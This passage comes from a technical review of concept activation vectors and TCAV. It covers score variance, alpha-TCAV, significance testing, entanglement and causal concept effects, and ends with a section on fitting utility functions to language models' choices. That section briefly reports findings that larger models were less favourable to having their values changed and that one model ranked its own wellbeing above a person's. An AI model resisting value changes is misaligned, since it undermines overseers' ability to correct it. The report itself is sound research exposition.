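- a small network that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, with the concepts "male" and "female"
- a sentiment classifier for film reviews and a small language model, with groups of adjectives as concepts
- CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, two models that combine images and text

They report that the variance of CAVs fell roughly as 1/N throughout, but the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same in most settings.

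The curves fitted to the results are more mixed. The table gives the values these curves imply, averaged over three texture concepts, for one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50.

| How the CAV is computed | CAV variance, N = 10 | CAV variance, N = 300 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, N = 10 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
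| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

If the variance fell exactly as 1/N, it would drop by 97% between the two sizes. It dropped by 95% with the difference of means, but by only 37% with the support vector machine. Perhaps 300 random images are too few for the theorem to apply to the support vector machine, or the training procedure adds further randomness. The TCAV score became more stable with all three methods, most of all with the difference of means.

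A standard deviation of a few hundredths would rarely change a conclusion about zebras and stripes. The income network was much less stable. With support vector machines and 300 random examples, the fitted curves for one layer imply a standard deviation of 0.24 for "female" and 0.32 for "male". A concept could easily appear to raise the predicted chance of a high income in one run and lower it in the next. With the difference of means, the standard deviation in the same layer was about 0.08.

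Wenkmann and Garreau also changed the layer, the scaling of the activations and the strength of the penalty on large weights. These choices affected how much the CAVs varied at a given N, so a sample size that works for one network may not be enough for another.

### Their advice: one large run or many small ones

Wenkmann and Garreau give different advice for directions and scores. They advise people who need a stable direction, for example to remove a bias from a network or to steer its outputs, to use the difference of means with as many random images as is practical. Martin had already recommended this method for making TCAV scores more consistent in a Cambridge master's thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019). The difference of means is about 46 times faster than logistic regression, according to a study that Wenkmann and Garreau cite.

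People who need a stable TCAV score should divide their random images among several runs and average the scores. If the variance of one score hardly depends on N, using fewer images per run barely increases it, and averaging s independent runs divides it by s. With 2,000 random images in total, Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the average fell as they increased the number of runs. Doubling the number of runs multiplied the computing time by about 1.5.

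### What splitting does to the average

Schnoor and colleagues challenge the second piece of advice. Each small run produces a noisier CAV, which gives more wrong signs, so averaging many such runs pulls the score towards 0.5.

Suppose an image has μ/σ = 0.1, so its true sensitivity is positive, and the analyst has 400 examples. A single run with all 400 finds a positive sensitivity 98% of the time. If the analyst divides them into 16 runs of 25, each run finds a positive sensitivity only 69% of the time, so the average across runs is about 0.69. This average has a lower standard deviation than the single run's result (0.12 instead of 0.15), but it is much further from the correct answer of 1.

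For an image with a true sensitivity of zero, splitting leaves the average at 0.5 but reduces the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.125. Splitting therefore helps most with images on which the concept has no effect, and it makes weak but real effects look weaker.

### Replacing the sign with a smooth function

Schnoor and colleagues' alternative, α-TCAV, keeps all the examples in one run. An image with sensitivity S contributes Φ(αS) instead of 0 or 1. This value rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as S increases and equals 0.5 when S is zero. A very large α gives ordinary TCAV again, and an α near zero gives every image a value close to 0.5.

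They propose two values of α. Both depend on how much S would vary if the analyst drew new examples.

- α† is 1 divided by the standard deviation of S. Φ(α†S) is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, for someone who considered all values equally likely beforehand.
- α* is α† divided by √(s − 1). It gives the same expected score as averaging s smaller runs, without carrying them out.

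If each zebra's sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the alternative is five runs, then α† is 10 and α* is 5.

| Score | First CAV | Second CAV |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.75 | 1 |
| α-TCAV with α† = 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| α-TCAV with α* = 5 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Image 3 causes most of the change in every row, but with α* its contribution rises only from 0.40 to 0.58 instead of from 0 to 1. Martin considered a different remedy, using a threshold to remove noise from the scores. This keeps image 3's contribution from jumping, but the contribution of any image whose sensitivity is close to the threshold can still jump.

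In real networks the standard deviation differs from image to image, so Schnoor and colleagues estimate it separately for each image. With a difference-of-means CAV, the analyst can do this without rerunning TCAV. The analyst takes the dot product of the image's gradient with each concept and random activation vector, computes the variance of the results within each set, divides each variance by the size of its set, and adds the two results.

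The class score from α* provably never has a larger variance than the average of s runs, provided that the CAVs are normally distributed and their covariance is known. This is because the average of s runs contains extra noise from how the examples happened to fall into batches, and the smooth function replaces that noise with its expected value. For an image with a true sensitivity of zero, the variance falls by about a third.

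#### The bird experiments

Schnoor and colleagues tested α-TCAV on bird photographs with labelled attributes. They used ten attributes, ten species and three versions of a network, and drew 250 new sets of 40, 160 or 400 examples for each combination. The many-run method used five batches.

The results mostly matched the theory. α* gave nearly the same average scores as the five batches and had the lowest variance of the methods compared, while ordinary TCAV had the highest. The rankings of concepts hardly changed. The variance fell with more examples for every method, including ordinary TCAV, though generally more slowly than 1/N. So in this network, too few images had sensitivities near zero to stop the score's variance from falling.

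The experiment also exposed a problem that smoothing can't solve. Some attributes are common in certain species, so a CAV for one of them may partly point towards the species. Schnoor and colleagues computed a second reference direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species. The share of images with positive sensitivity sometimes differed considerably between the two reference directions. α† best predicted the sensitivity signs from the ordinary direction, while α* was generally more reliable for those from the species-balanced one.

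α-TCAV does not measure the size of an effect either. As the number of examples grows, the standard deviation of S shrinks and α† increases, so even a tiny positive sensitivity eventually contributes almost 1. The smooth score expresses confidence about the sign.

### When to split the examples

The two papers disagree partly because they analyse different situations. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept images fixed and use all of them in every run, so only the random images have to be divided. Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept images as a sample too, and the procedure they criticise divides both sets. With 50 concept images and ten runs, each run would have only five, which makes splitting much more harmful.

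Rerunning TCAV with the same concept images and new random sets measures only the uncertainty that comes from the random images. If a difference-of-means CAV is built from 50 concept images and 2,000 random ones, and activations vary equally in both groups, the two groups contribute to the CAV's variance in proportion to 1/50 and 1/2,000. The random images therefore account for only about 2% of it. Scores that agree closely across random sets can make the CAV look far more certain than it is.

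Splitting with fixed concept images is therefore reasonable for someone who uses standard TCAV software and wants to report an average that others can reproduce. α* is better for someone who can also estimate the standard deviation of each sensitivity, because it gives the same expected score with less noise. Using all the data at once with α† is better for finding out whether the sensitivities are really positive.

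The conflict between large runs and many runs matters less when random images are easy to get. An analyst who can draw 2,000 new photographs for every run needs to choose between the two only to save computing time. The choice is harder to avoid with medical scans, where even random examples may be scarce.

### What the significance test assumes

Kim and colleagues' t-test compares the average TCAV score over many random sets with 0.5, the expected score for a CAV trained to separate two random sets. Swapping those two sets reverses the CAV, so a score of 0.8 is as likely as a score of 0.2 (ignoring sensitivities of exactly zero).

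*Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, a 2023 paper on finding concepts automatically, interprets a TCAV score of 0.5 to mean that a concept helps for half of the images and hurts for the other half. Random CAVs can also average 0.5 by scoring 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the rest.

Many researchers measure this baseline instead of assuming it. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes training CAVs on pairs of random sets and comparing their scores with the concept's scores, using a t-test that allows unequal variances. The average score for the random pairs is often very close to 0.5. *Unifying VXAI* lists 15 works that check explanations against random or naive ones.

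An irrelevant concept, however, does not behave like a random set. Photographs of stripes resemble one another in many ways. They may all be close-ups, for example. The same photographs appear in every run, so the CAVs all lean in a similar direction, and their average score will almost never be exactly 0.5. With enough runs, the test will detect the difference however small it is. Suppose the average score is 0.52 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.15:

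| Runs | t-statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 3.0 | 0.003 |

Kim and colleagues divide the significance threshold by two to allow for multiple tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, this concept would still pass with their 500 runs, although its score barely differs from that of a random direction.

A software implementation can make the test even easier to pass. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the Captum software library, uses the same classifier to compute a score for stripes and a score for the random set, so the two add up to 1, as in 0.98 and 0.02. The tutorial then runs a t-test between four stripe scores and the four corresponding random scores as if they were independent. This makes the t-statistic √2 times as large as in a test of the stripe scores against 0.5 and doubles the degrees of freedom, which turns a p-value of 0.18 into 0.05. The error is harmless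 for zebras because their stripe scores are close to 1, but it could matter for a weaker concept.

#### A reproducible score can describe a trivial effect

A p-value does not measure how much a concept matters, although the tutorial takes one below 0.05 as a sign that the concept is important to the prediction. As *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* explains, a p-value is the probability that random data would produce an effect at least as strong as the one observed. Suppose moving towards "striped" raises every zebra's score by a thousandth of a point. The TCAV score could be 1 for every random set, and the test would reject 0.5 decisively. Schrouff and colleagues' basketball network, where race had a high TCAV score but a very small effect, shows that this can happen in practice. An important concept can also fail the test, as x₁ does in the model x₁·x₂.

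### False positives and a stricter test

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) measured how often TCAV's test finds effects that probably don't exist. They tested textures for great white sharks and colours for aprons, concepts that seemed unrelated to those classes. In GoogLeNet, the t-test found these concepts significant in every layer they tried, even after correction for multiple tests.

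Their own method, RCAV, makes two changes. Instead of using the gradient, it moves each image's activations a fixed distance along the CAV and records how much the predicted probability of the class changes. It also replaces the t-test with a permutation test:

1. Shuffle the labels of the concept images, so that "striped" no longer refers to the striped ones.
2. Train a CAV on the shuffled labels and compute its score.
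3. Repeat this up to 500 times.
4. Calculate the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. This share is the p-value.

To separate the effects of the two changes, Pfau and colleagues tried every combination on textures and sharks. The table shows how often each combination gave a false positive before correction for multiple tests. The middle row uses random directions in place of shuffled CAVs.

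| Test | Fixed step (RCAV) | Gradient (TCAV) |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 93% | 100% |
| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |

The stricter test made the larger difference, but neither change was enough on its own. With both changes and the correction for multiple tests, the rate fell to 0%. These figures depend on the assumption that GoogLeNet does not use texture to recognise sharks, which nobody has checked. If the network does use texture slightly, some of the "false" positives are correct.

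Pfau and colleagues explain that the scores of shuffled CAVs are not normally distributed and that the t-test underestimates how much they vary. Suppose an irrelevant concept scores 0.9 in every run, while shuffled CAVs score 0.05 or 0.95 equally often. The shuffled scores average 0.5, so with 100 runs of each, a t-test comparing the two averages gives a t-statistic of about 9. The permutation test instead measures how unusual the concept's score would be for a meaningless CAV. Every shuffled CAV's score is further from 0.5 than the concept's, so the p-value is 1.

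They also tested the fixed step on single images. They trained a network on tissue scans in which the cancerous samples had extra contrast, then changed the contrast of each scan slightly and recorded how the prediction changed. Given two scans, RCAV picked the one more sensitive to contrast 92% of the time and TCAV 45%. Guessing would give 50%. These results are from the layer where TCAV did worst. In three later layers, TCAV was right 68% to 70% of the time and RCAV 83% to 91%.

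### A test that cannot detect a real effect

The permutation test can't detect a concept in one of a network's last layers if only a weighted sum follows that layer. Pfau and colleagues point out that every CAV then scores 0 or 1, including the shuffled ones. The real concept's score can never be further from 0.5 than theirs, so its p-value is always 1.

In the bank's loan model, for example, moving towards "heavily indebted" lowers every applicant's score by 3.6 per unit, so the TCAV score is 0. A meaningless direction also gives a TCAV score of 0 or 1, so the concept would fail the permutation test even though it strongly affects who gets a loan.

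Comparing sizes instead of signs solves this problem. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) uses random directions as the baseline, without training CAVs on random images. In the loan model's two-activation layer, only about 3.5% of random directions have a sensitivity of at least 3.6, positive or negative, so the debt concept's sensitivity is unusually large. The same paper suggests grouping similar inputs and testing a concept within each group. This could reveal an effect such as that of x₁ in x₁·x₂, if the groups separate the two values of x₂.

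The size of a concept's measured effect can also change with the random set, even when the signs do not. In Captum's tutorial, stripes had a TCAV score of 1 in one layer of GoogLeNet with each of the first two random sets. The tutorial's measure of effect size was 2.20 with one set and 1.08 with the other.

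## Changing the concept images, the layer and the position of the concept

Even with unlimited random images, a CAV depends on the concept images, the layer, and where the concept appears in each image. A CAV may also differ from the direction along which the network represents the concept, because it is only the direction that best separates two sets of images.

### One network, two collections of photographs

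In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) twice explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They took their concept examples first from ADE20k, a collection of 19,733 labelled images, and then from Pascal, which has 10,103.

For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the CAVs from the two collections by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged only about 0.08, with 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock". The classifiers behind these CAVs separated their own images well, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since two CAVs from the same collection would not match exactly either. The researchers suspect that the main cause is that the collections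 differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

Surrogate explanations also change with the concept images. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the concepts present in each image. When the concept images came from ADE20k, the most important concepts for hockey arenas were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road, and dog was among the top concepts for cornfields. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept images that resemble the network's training data, but acknowledge that few image collections have concept labels.

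### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network recognises the toilet and infers the room from it. This is doubtful if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the two using average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images containing something above images without it. They adjusted the measure so that scores for rare and common things are comparable. Bathrooms scored 43%, toilets 40%, showers 19% and bathtubs 11%. The median was 37.5% for scene classes and 7.6% for concepts. In a collection of bird photographs, the median was 65.9% for species and 2.3% for concepts.

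The comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of an existing network. A network could represent a concept in a way that no linear classifier detects, but TCAV could not use such a concept, because a CAV is a linear direction.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how many concepts people can handle. They asked 125 people to mark the concepts present in an image and guess which of four classes the network had chosen. The last column shows how often the explanation led to the right class when it used the concepts people had marked.

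| Concepts to check | Share of concepts present that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72% | 17 seconds | 65% |
| 16 | 61% | 28 seconds | 63% |
| 32 | 57% | 46 seconds | 64% |

People who saw example images of each class instead of concepts were right 60% of the time and took only 12 seconds. When participants were asked how many concepts they would like, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend at most 32. That limit reflects what people preferred, because accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts and the researchers did not test larger numbers.

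### Why two layers can give different answers

In *Explaining Explainability*, Angus Nicolson and colleagues examine whether CAVs in two layers can have the same effect on a network. Let f be the part of the network that turns the earlier layer's activations, a, into the later layer's. A CAV u in the earlier layer is consistent with a CAV v in the later one if

f(a + u) = f(a) + v for every a

The step v must therefore equal f(a + u) − f(a) for every a. Taking the derivative shows that f must have the same slope at a and at a + u. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats with every step u. A neural network is very unlikely to have this form.

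In the bank's loan model, for example, we can treat the inputs, income and debt, as the earlier layer and the intermediate values a₁ and a₂ as the later one. A raise of $10,000 increases a₁ by 1 for Ana but leaves it at zero for Ben, so no single step in the later layer matches the raise for both.

The TCAV score for "higher income" also changes between the layers. At the inputs it is 0.5, because a small raise in income increases only Ana's loan score. Suppose that in the next layer, high earners have a larger a₁ on average but the same a₂ as other people. The CAV is then (1, 0), the sensitivity is 2 for both applicants, and the TCAV score is 1. This score includes the effect of increasing Ben's a₁, even though a small raise in his income would not increase it.

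Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called Elements to study such effects. Each image contains four shapes that vary in colour, texture, size, brightness and position. The classes are combinations of properties, such as "striped triangles", so the researchers know which concepts should matter. Their network classified 99.98% of validation images correctly.

For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" appeared to raise the class score in one layer and lower it in the next. Similarly, in a network trained on ordinary photographs, stripes appeared to raise the scores for tigers and leopards in a late layer but to have no effect in earlier ones, although linear classifiers detected stripes in all of these layers with over 96% accuracy.

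Nicolson and colleagues used |2p − 1| to measure how much layers agree, where p is the share of layers in which a concept's TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on photographs. Layers split evenly in only 5.5% of cases on Elements and 2.1% on photographs, but 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less. A score of 0.5 means that one layer in four disagrees with the rest. An analyst who tests only one layer could therefore easily report a direction that other layers contradict.

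### Red triangles and neckties

A CAV for one concept can also capture another that often occurs with it, which researchers call entanglement. Nicolson and colleagues made a version of Elements in which only triangles could be red. TCAV then gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles", although the class does not depend on colour. When colour and shape were independent, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers.

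A small calculation shows how this happens. This version has three colours and four shapes, but only triangles can be red, which leaves nine combinations. Suppose these are equally common, and a layer has one activation that is 1 for red things and another that is 1 for triangles. Red things have activations (1, 1), while the average over all things is (1/9, 1/3). The difference is (8/9, 2/3), which gives a CAV of (0.8, 0.6) after scaling to length 1. If the network's output depends only on the triangle activation, the sensitivity to "red" is 0.6 for every image, and the TCAV score is 1.

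Nicolson and colleagues think their network did not use colour, because it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. But every red object was a triangle, so a network that used redness as a sign of a triangle would also have made no mistakes on these images. Showing the network red striped squares would be a better test.

Concepts that exclude each other cause a related problem. Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAV for "red" often points away from "blue" and "green", so a high score for "red" may partly reflect the absence of other colours.

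In the celebrity photographs that Rane and colleagues discuss, beards and neckties appear almost exclusively in pictures of men, and the CAVs for the two concepts point in nearly the same direction. When researchers moved a generated face towards "necktie", it also gained facial hair. Rane and colleagues argue that testing one concept at a time cannot separate its contribution from those of correlated concepts, much as race could stand in for missing features in surrogates of COMPAS.

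### Stripes on the left and stripes on the right

In a convolutional network, many layers keep a separate group of activations for each region of the image, so a CAV has components for each region too. Nicolson and colleagues suggest drawing a map of the length of the CAV's components in each region. If every concept image has stripes on the right, the values on the map are large on the right and close to zero on the left. The TCAV score then measures almost none of the model's sensitivity to stripes on the left.

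This dependence can also help reveal whether a network uses position. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left", which it could recognise only by using position. For this class, CAVs from images with stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for stripes on the right were often no different from those of random CAVs. The ordinary CAV for "striped" also had a high score, but this did not reveal that position mattered.

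### Checking the CAVs in a melanoma detector

Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking whether the CAVs of related concepts have the expected similarities, and mapping where each CAV is large. They tried this on a network that detects melanoma, using skin features that experts had labelled.

With random skin images as the contrast, the classifiers for medical features were only 50% to 65% accurate, where 50% is chance. Contrasting each feature with images that lacked it raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but the CAVs then had implausible similarities. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity only with the one for "irregular vascular structures", although the two have opposite meanings for a doctor. This is probably because both CAVs used the same contrast images.

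Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores. Yet with both sets, irregular features tended to raise the melanoma score, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. Plausible and consistent scores are therefore not enough to show that a CAV represents its concept. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, also warn that CAVs can depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary" choice of examples without the concept. Adding more examples of the same kind would not reduce this dependence.

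The position maps also showed that the CAV for "dark borders", the black borders in some photographs, mainly represented borders at the top. Flipping the concept images at random made the classifier more accurate, but the map improved only slightly. For "ruler", the TCAV score suggested a positive effect on the melanoma prediction in one layer and a negative effect in another, although the classifiers for the two layers differed in accuracy by less than 1%.

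### The direction that separates best

A classifier can separate two sets of images perfectly and still give the wrong direction for the concept. Suppose a layer has two activations, and stripes add 1 to the first while the lighting adds the same amount, positive or negative, to both.

| Image | First activation | Second activation | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, dim | −2 | −2 | 0 |
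| Plain, bright | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Striped, dim | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Striped, bright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first activation alone does not separate striped images from plain ones, because a plain bright image has a higher value than a striped dim one. Subtracting the second activation cancels the lighting and separates the two groups perfectly, so a support vector machine gives the CAV (0.71, −0.71). But adding stripes to an image changes only the first activation, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). The average striped image minus the average plain image is exactly (1, 0), because the lighting averages out.

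The error can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the class score is the first activation plus twice the second. Adding stripes raises this score by 1, but the sensitivity along the classifier's CAV is 0.71 − 2 × 0.71 = −0.71, so the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Frederik Pahde and colleagues derive how far the classifier's direction turns. Suppose the lighting has a variance of 0.5 in each activation, and each activation also has independent noise with variance σ². If the first activation has a weight of 1, the weight on the second that best cancels the noise is

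w₂ = −0.5 / (σ² + 0.5)

This is −1 without independent noise and −0.5 when the independent noise is as large as the effect of the lighting. The classifier's direction approaches the concept's only when the independent noise is much larger than that effect.

The units of the activations can also make a classifier's weights misleading. If an analyst multiplies the first activation by 10, stripes have ten times the effect on it, but an unpenalised logistic regression gives it a tenth of the weight. The difference of means for that activation correctly becomes ten times as large.

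#### Tests of pattern-based CAVs

A classifier predicts the concept from the activations. Pahde and colleagues instead predict the activations from whether the concept is present, and call the result a pattern-based CAV. When concepts are labelled only as present or absent, this CAV equals the difference of means, which Wenkmann and Garreau recommend because it varies less between random sets. *ConEx* (2026), a method for concept-based heat maps, also uses the difference of means and takes examples of other concepts as the contrast.

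To find a concept's true direction, Pahde and colleagues subtracted the activations of paired images that differed only in the concept, such as a skin photograph with and without a timestamp. They compared both kinds of CAV with these differences in VGG16, a convolutional network, on three datasets. The pattern-based CAVs were closer to the differences in every convolutional layer, although the classifier-based CAVs were better at separating the images.

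They also ran TCAV on artificial pictures of birds. One body part defined each of the ten classes and the other parts were random, so the networks had to use the defining part. A TCAV score close to 0.5 would therefore be wrong. In two of the three networks in the main comparison, pattern-based CAVs always gave the most extreme score possible, 0 or 1, while CAVs from classifiers sometimes gave less extreme scores. In the third, all methods gave extreme scores.

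The strongest evidence comes from using the CAVs to change a network. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma photographs in a training set, so that the network would learn to associate timestamps with melanoma. They then retrained the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp CAV. If the CAV pointed in the right direction, timestamps should have had less influence afterwards. The table shows the results for VGG16.

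| Network | Accuracy without timestamps | Accuracy with timestamps on every photograph |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82% | 28% |
| Support vector machine CAV | 81% | 36% |
| Pattern-based CAV | 80% | 69% |

The advantage was smaller in other networks. In a vision transformer, a different type of image network, the pattern-based CAV led to 73% accuracy with timestamps, compared with 72% for the best classifier. Pahde and colleagues note that a classifier may be better for detecting whether a concept is present.

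Pattern-based CAVs do not solve entanglement. If the striped photographs were also brighter on average, differences in lighting would no longer cancel out, and the difference of means would point partly towards brightness. The misleading CAV of (0.8, 0.6) for "red" was also a difference of means. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

### Do TCAV scores carry over to other skin photographs?

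Hospitals use different cameras and settings, and a network trained on one hospital's images often performs worse on another's. In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether TCAV scores also differ between image collections. They trained 48 networks, 16 on each of three collections of skin photographs, and calculated every network's TCAV scores on all three. The eight concepts came from a checklist that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma.

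They reversed the scores for concepts that should count against a diagnosis, so that 1 always meant the expected response, then averaged across groups of concepts. For each network, they recorded the largest difference in this average between collections. The median difference was between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the training data and the group of concepts, and the largest was 0.24. They concluded that TCAV is mostly unaffected by such changes in the images.

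This does not contradict the results of Ramaswamy and colleagues, who changed the images that define the concept. Schwinghammer and colleagues took all their concept images from one dataset, so each network's CAVs stayed the same and only the photographs being scored changed. Averaging across concepts may also hide changes, since a rise for one concept can cancel a fall for another. Schwinghammer and colleagues also tested a layer near the end of each network. If only a weighted sum followed such a layer, the TCAV score could not differ between collections of photographs. With a few more steps after the layer, the scores can differ, but stable scores are less surprising there than they would be earlier in the network.

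### Changing the concept in the image

TCAV measures what happens when activations move along a CAV. To find out whether a network uses a concept, one can instead change the concept in the image and observe the output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a network's output f as

CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

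Here E means the average over images, and "do" means adding or removing the concept while leaving everything else unchanged. This differs from comparing images that contain the concept with images that do not, because those images may differ in other ways.

Goyal and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, and the rest were green. The network gave the same answer when the researchers recoloured a bar, so the causal effect of colour was zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.

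They repeated the comparison with other proportions, and with photographs of bathrooms and showers that had an object pasted into them. A causal effect of 1 would mean that the concept alone determines the answer.

| Images and concept | Share of first class with concept | Share of second class with concept | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
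| Bars, red | 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Bars, red | 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% | 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The two measures rise together, but TCAV gives high scores even where the concept has little or no effect. Goyal and colleagues attribute these high scores to the correlation between concept and class. Another reason is that a TCAV score does not measure the size of the effect. For rooms, the scores are 0.94 and 1.00, although one effect is about twice as large as the other.

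A causal effect is still an average, so it can also miss a concept that the network uses. In the model x₁·x₂, for example, the opposite effects of x₁ cancel. Averaging the absolute changes instead, as Goyal and colleagues did in an experiment with coloured digits, would detect x₁ but not show when its effect reverses.

#### Generating the changed image

Recolouring a drawn bar is easy, but nobody can replace a male doctor in a photograph with a female one and keep everything else the same. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images, to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. When they generated both images in a pair, the estimates were close to the true effects. For example, they estimated 0.59 for the most biased bars, where the true effect was 0.58, and 0.65 for the most biased rooms, where it was 0.69. When they used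 a real image and generated only its altered version, the estimates for these two cases were 0.30 and 0.35, about half the true effects.

The generator can learn the same correlations that distort TCAV's results. If cars and bicycles usually appear together in its training images, it may add a car along with a bicycle, and the analyst would then attribute the car's effect to the bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. A concept that is irrelevant by design should have an effect near zero, and changing the class itself should have a large effect. Their generator for coloured digits passed both, with an effect of 0.003 for a meaningless label and 0.152 for the digit itself, out of a maximum of 0.2. They point out that passing these checks does not prove the other estimates right.

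For photographs of faces, they had no true effects to compare with, so they used a second image generator to estimate how much blonde hair affected a network that classifies faces as male or female. When 60% of the women and 40% of the men in the training images were blonde, the two generators gave effects of about 0.05, while the TCAV score was 0.76. The two generators' agreement is encouraging, but both could make the same mistake, for example by changing make-up along with hair colour. The autoencoder also needs a concept label for every image it trains on, whereas TCAV can work with a few dozen examples.

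## Language models: fitted preferences and trait directions

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it has no short list of features for a decision tree to split on. Researchers have adapted both surrogates and concept tests to language models. They build a surrogate by fitting a simple formula to the model's answers to a chosen set of questions, and they test for concepts using contrasting prompts instead of contrasting photographs.

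### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which outcome in each pair they would prefer. The prompt allowed only the answers "A" and "B". A preference here means only that the model picks one outcome more often than the other.

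They summarised each model's choices with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that those with higher numbers usually win:

1. Ask about some of the pairs in both orders, usually ten times per prompt, and record how often the model picks each outcome.
2. Assume that the utility of outcome x varies from answer to answer, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The predicted chance that the model picks x over y is then Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.
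3. Find the means and variances that best fit the recorded choices.
4. Ask about more pairs, favouring those with similar means and few earlier comparisons, and fit again.
5. Check the predictions on pairs left out of the fitting.

Suppose every variance is 0.5 and the means are 1 for $10,000, 0 for a car and −1 for $1,000. The formula predicts that the model will pick $10,000 over the car 84% of the time, and the car over $1,000 equally often. It also predicts that the model will pick $10,000 in 98% of comparisons with $1,000, even if nobody has asked it about that pair.

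The fitted function is a global surrogate that uses 1,000 numbers to represent 124,750 possible pairs. The question set corresponds to the inputs on which an analyst fits a tree, so the surrogate covers only choices like those in the set.

Mazeika and colleagues found that held-out accuracy increased with model size. Cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting for seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, with a range of 88.9% to 100% across the 28 combinations.

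These figures are high, but accuracy is a lenient measure. Mazeika and colleagues reduced each pair to its more frequent choice, so a 51% preference counted the same as a 99% one. Many pairs are also easy to predict. Even an imprecise surrogate can rank a kayak above an asteroid impact, another of the 500 outcomes.

### What the utilities seemed to show

To compare how much a model values different groups, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people N in each outcome and fitted the curve

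U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If a were 2, the same gap in b would give a ratio of about 3. The ratio grows exponentially with the gap divided by a, so modest differences in utility can produce large exchange rates.

They reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They also found that larger models were less favourable to having their values changed. They concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

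They supported this conclusion with evidence beyond the fit. Linear classifiers could predict the utilities from the activations of larger models. This shows that the activations contain the information, but a network can represent something without using it, as the bar-sorting network did with colour. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

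Finally, they retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly with six citizens per question. The model's agreement with the majority vote on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Training can therefore change a model's answers to such questions, but this experiment does not test whether the utilities guide the rest of its behaviour. In open-ended questions, the model named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before retraining.

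### A neutral option

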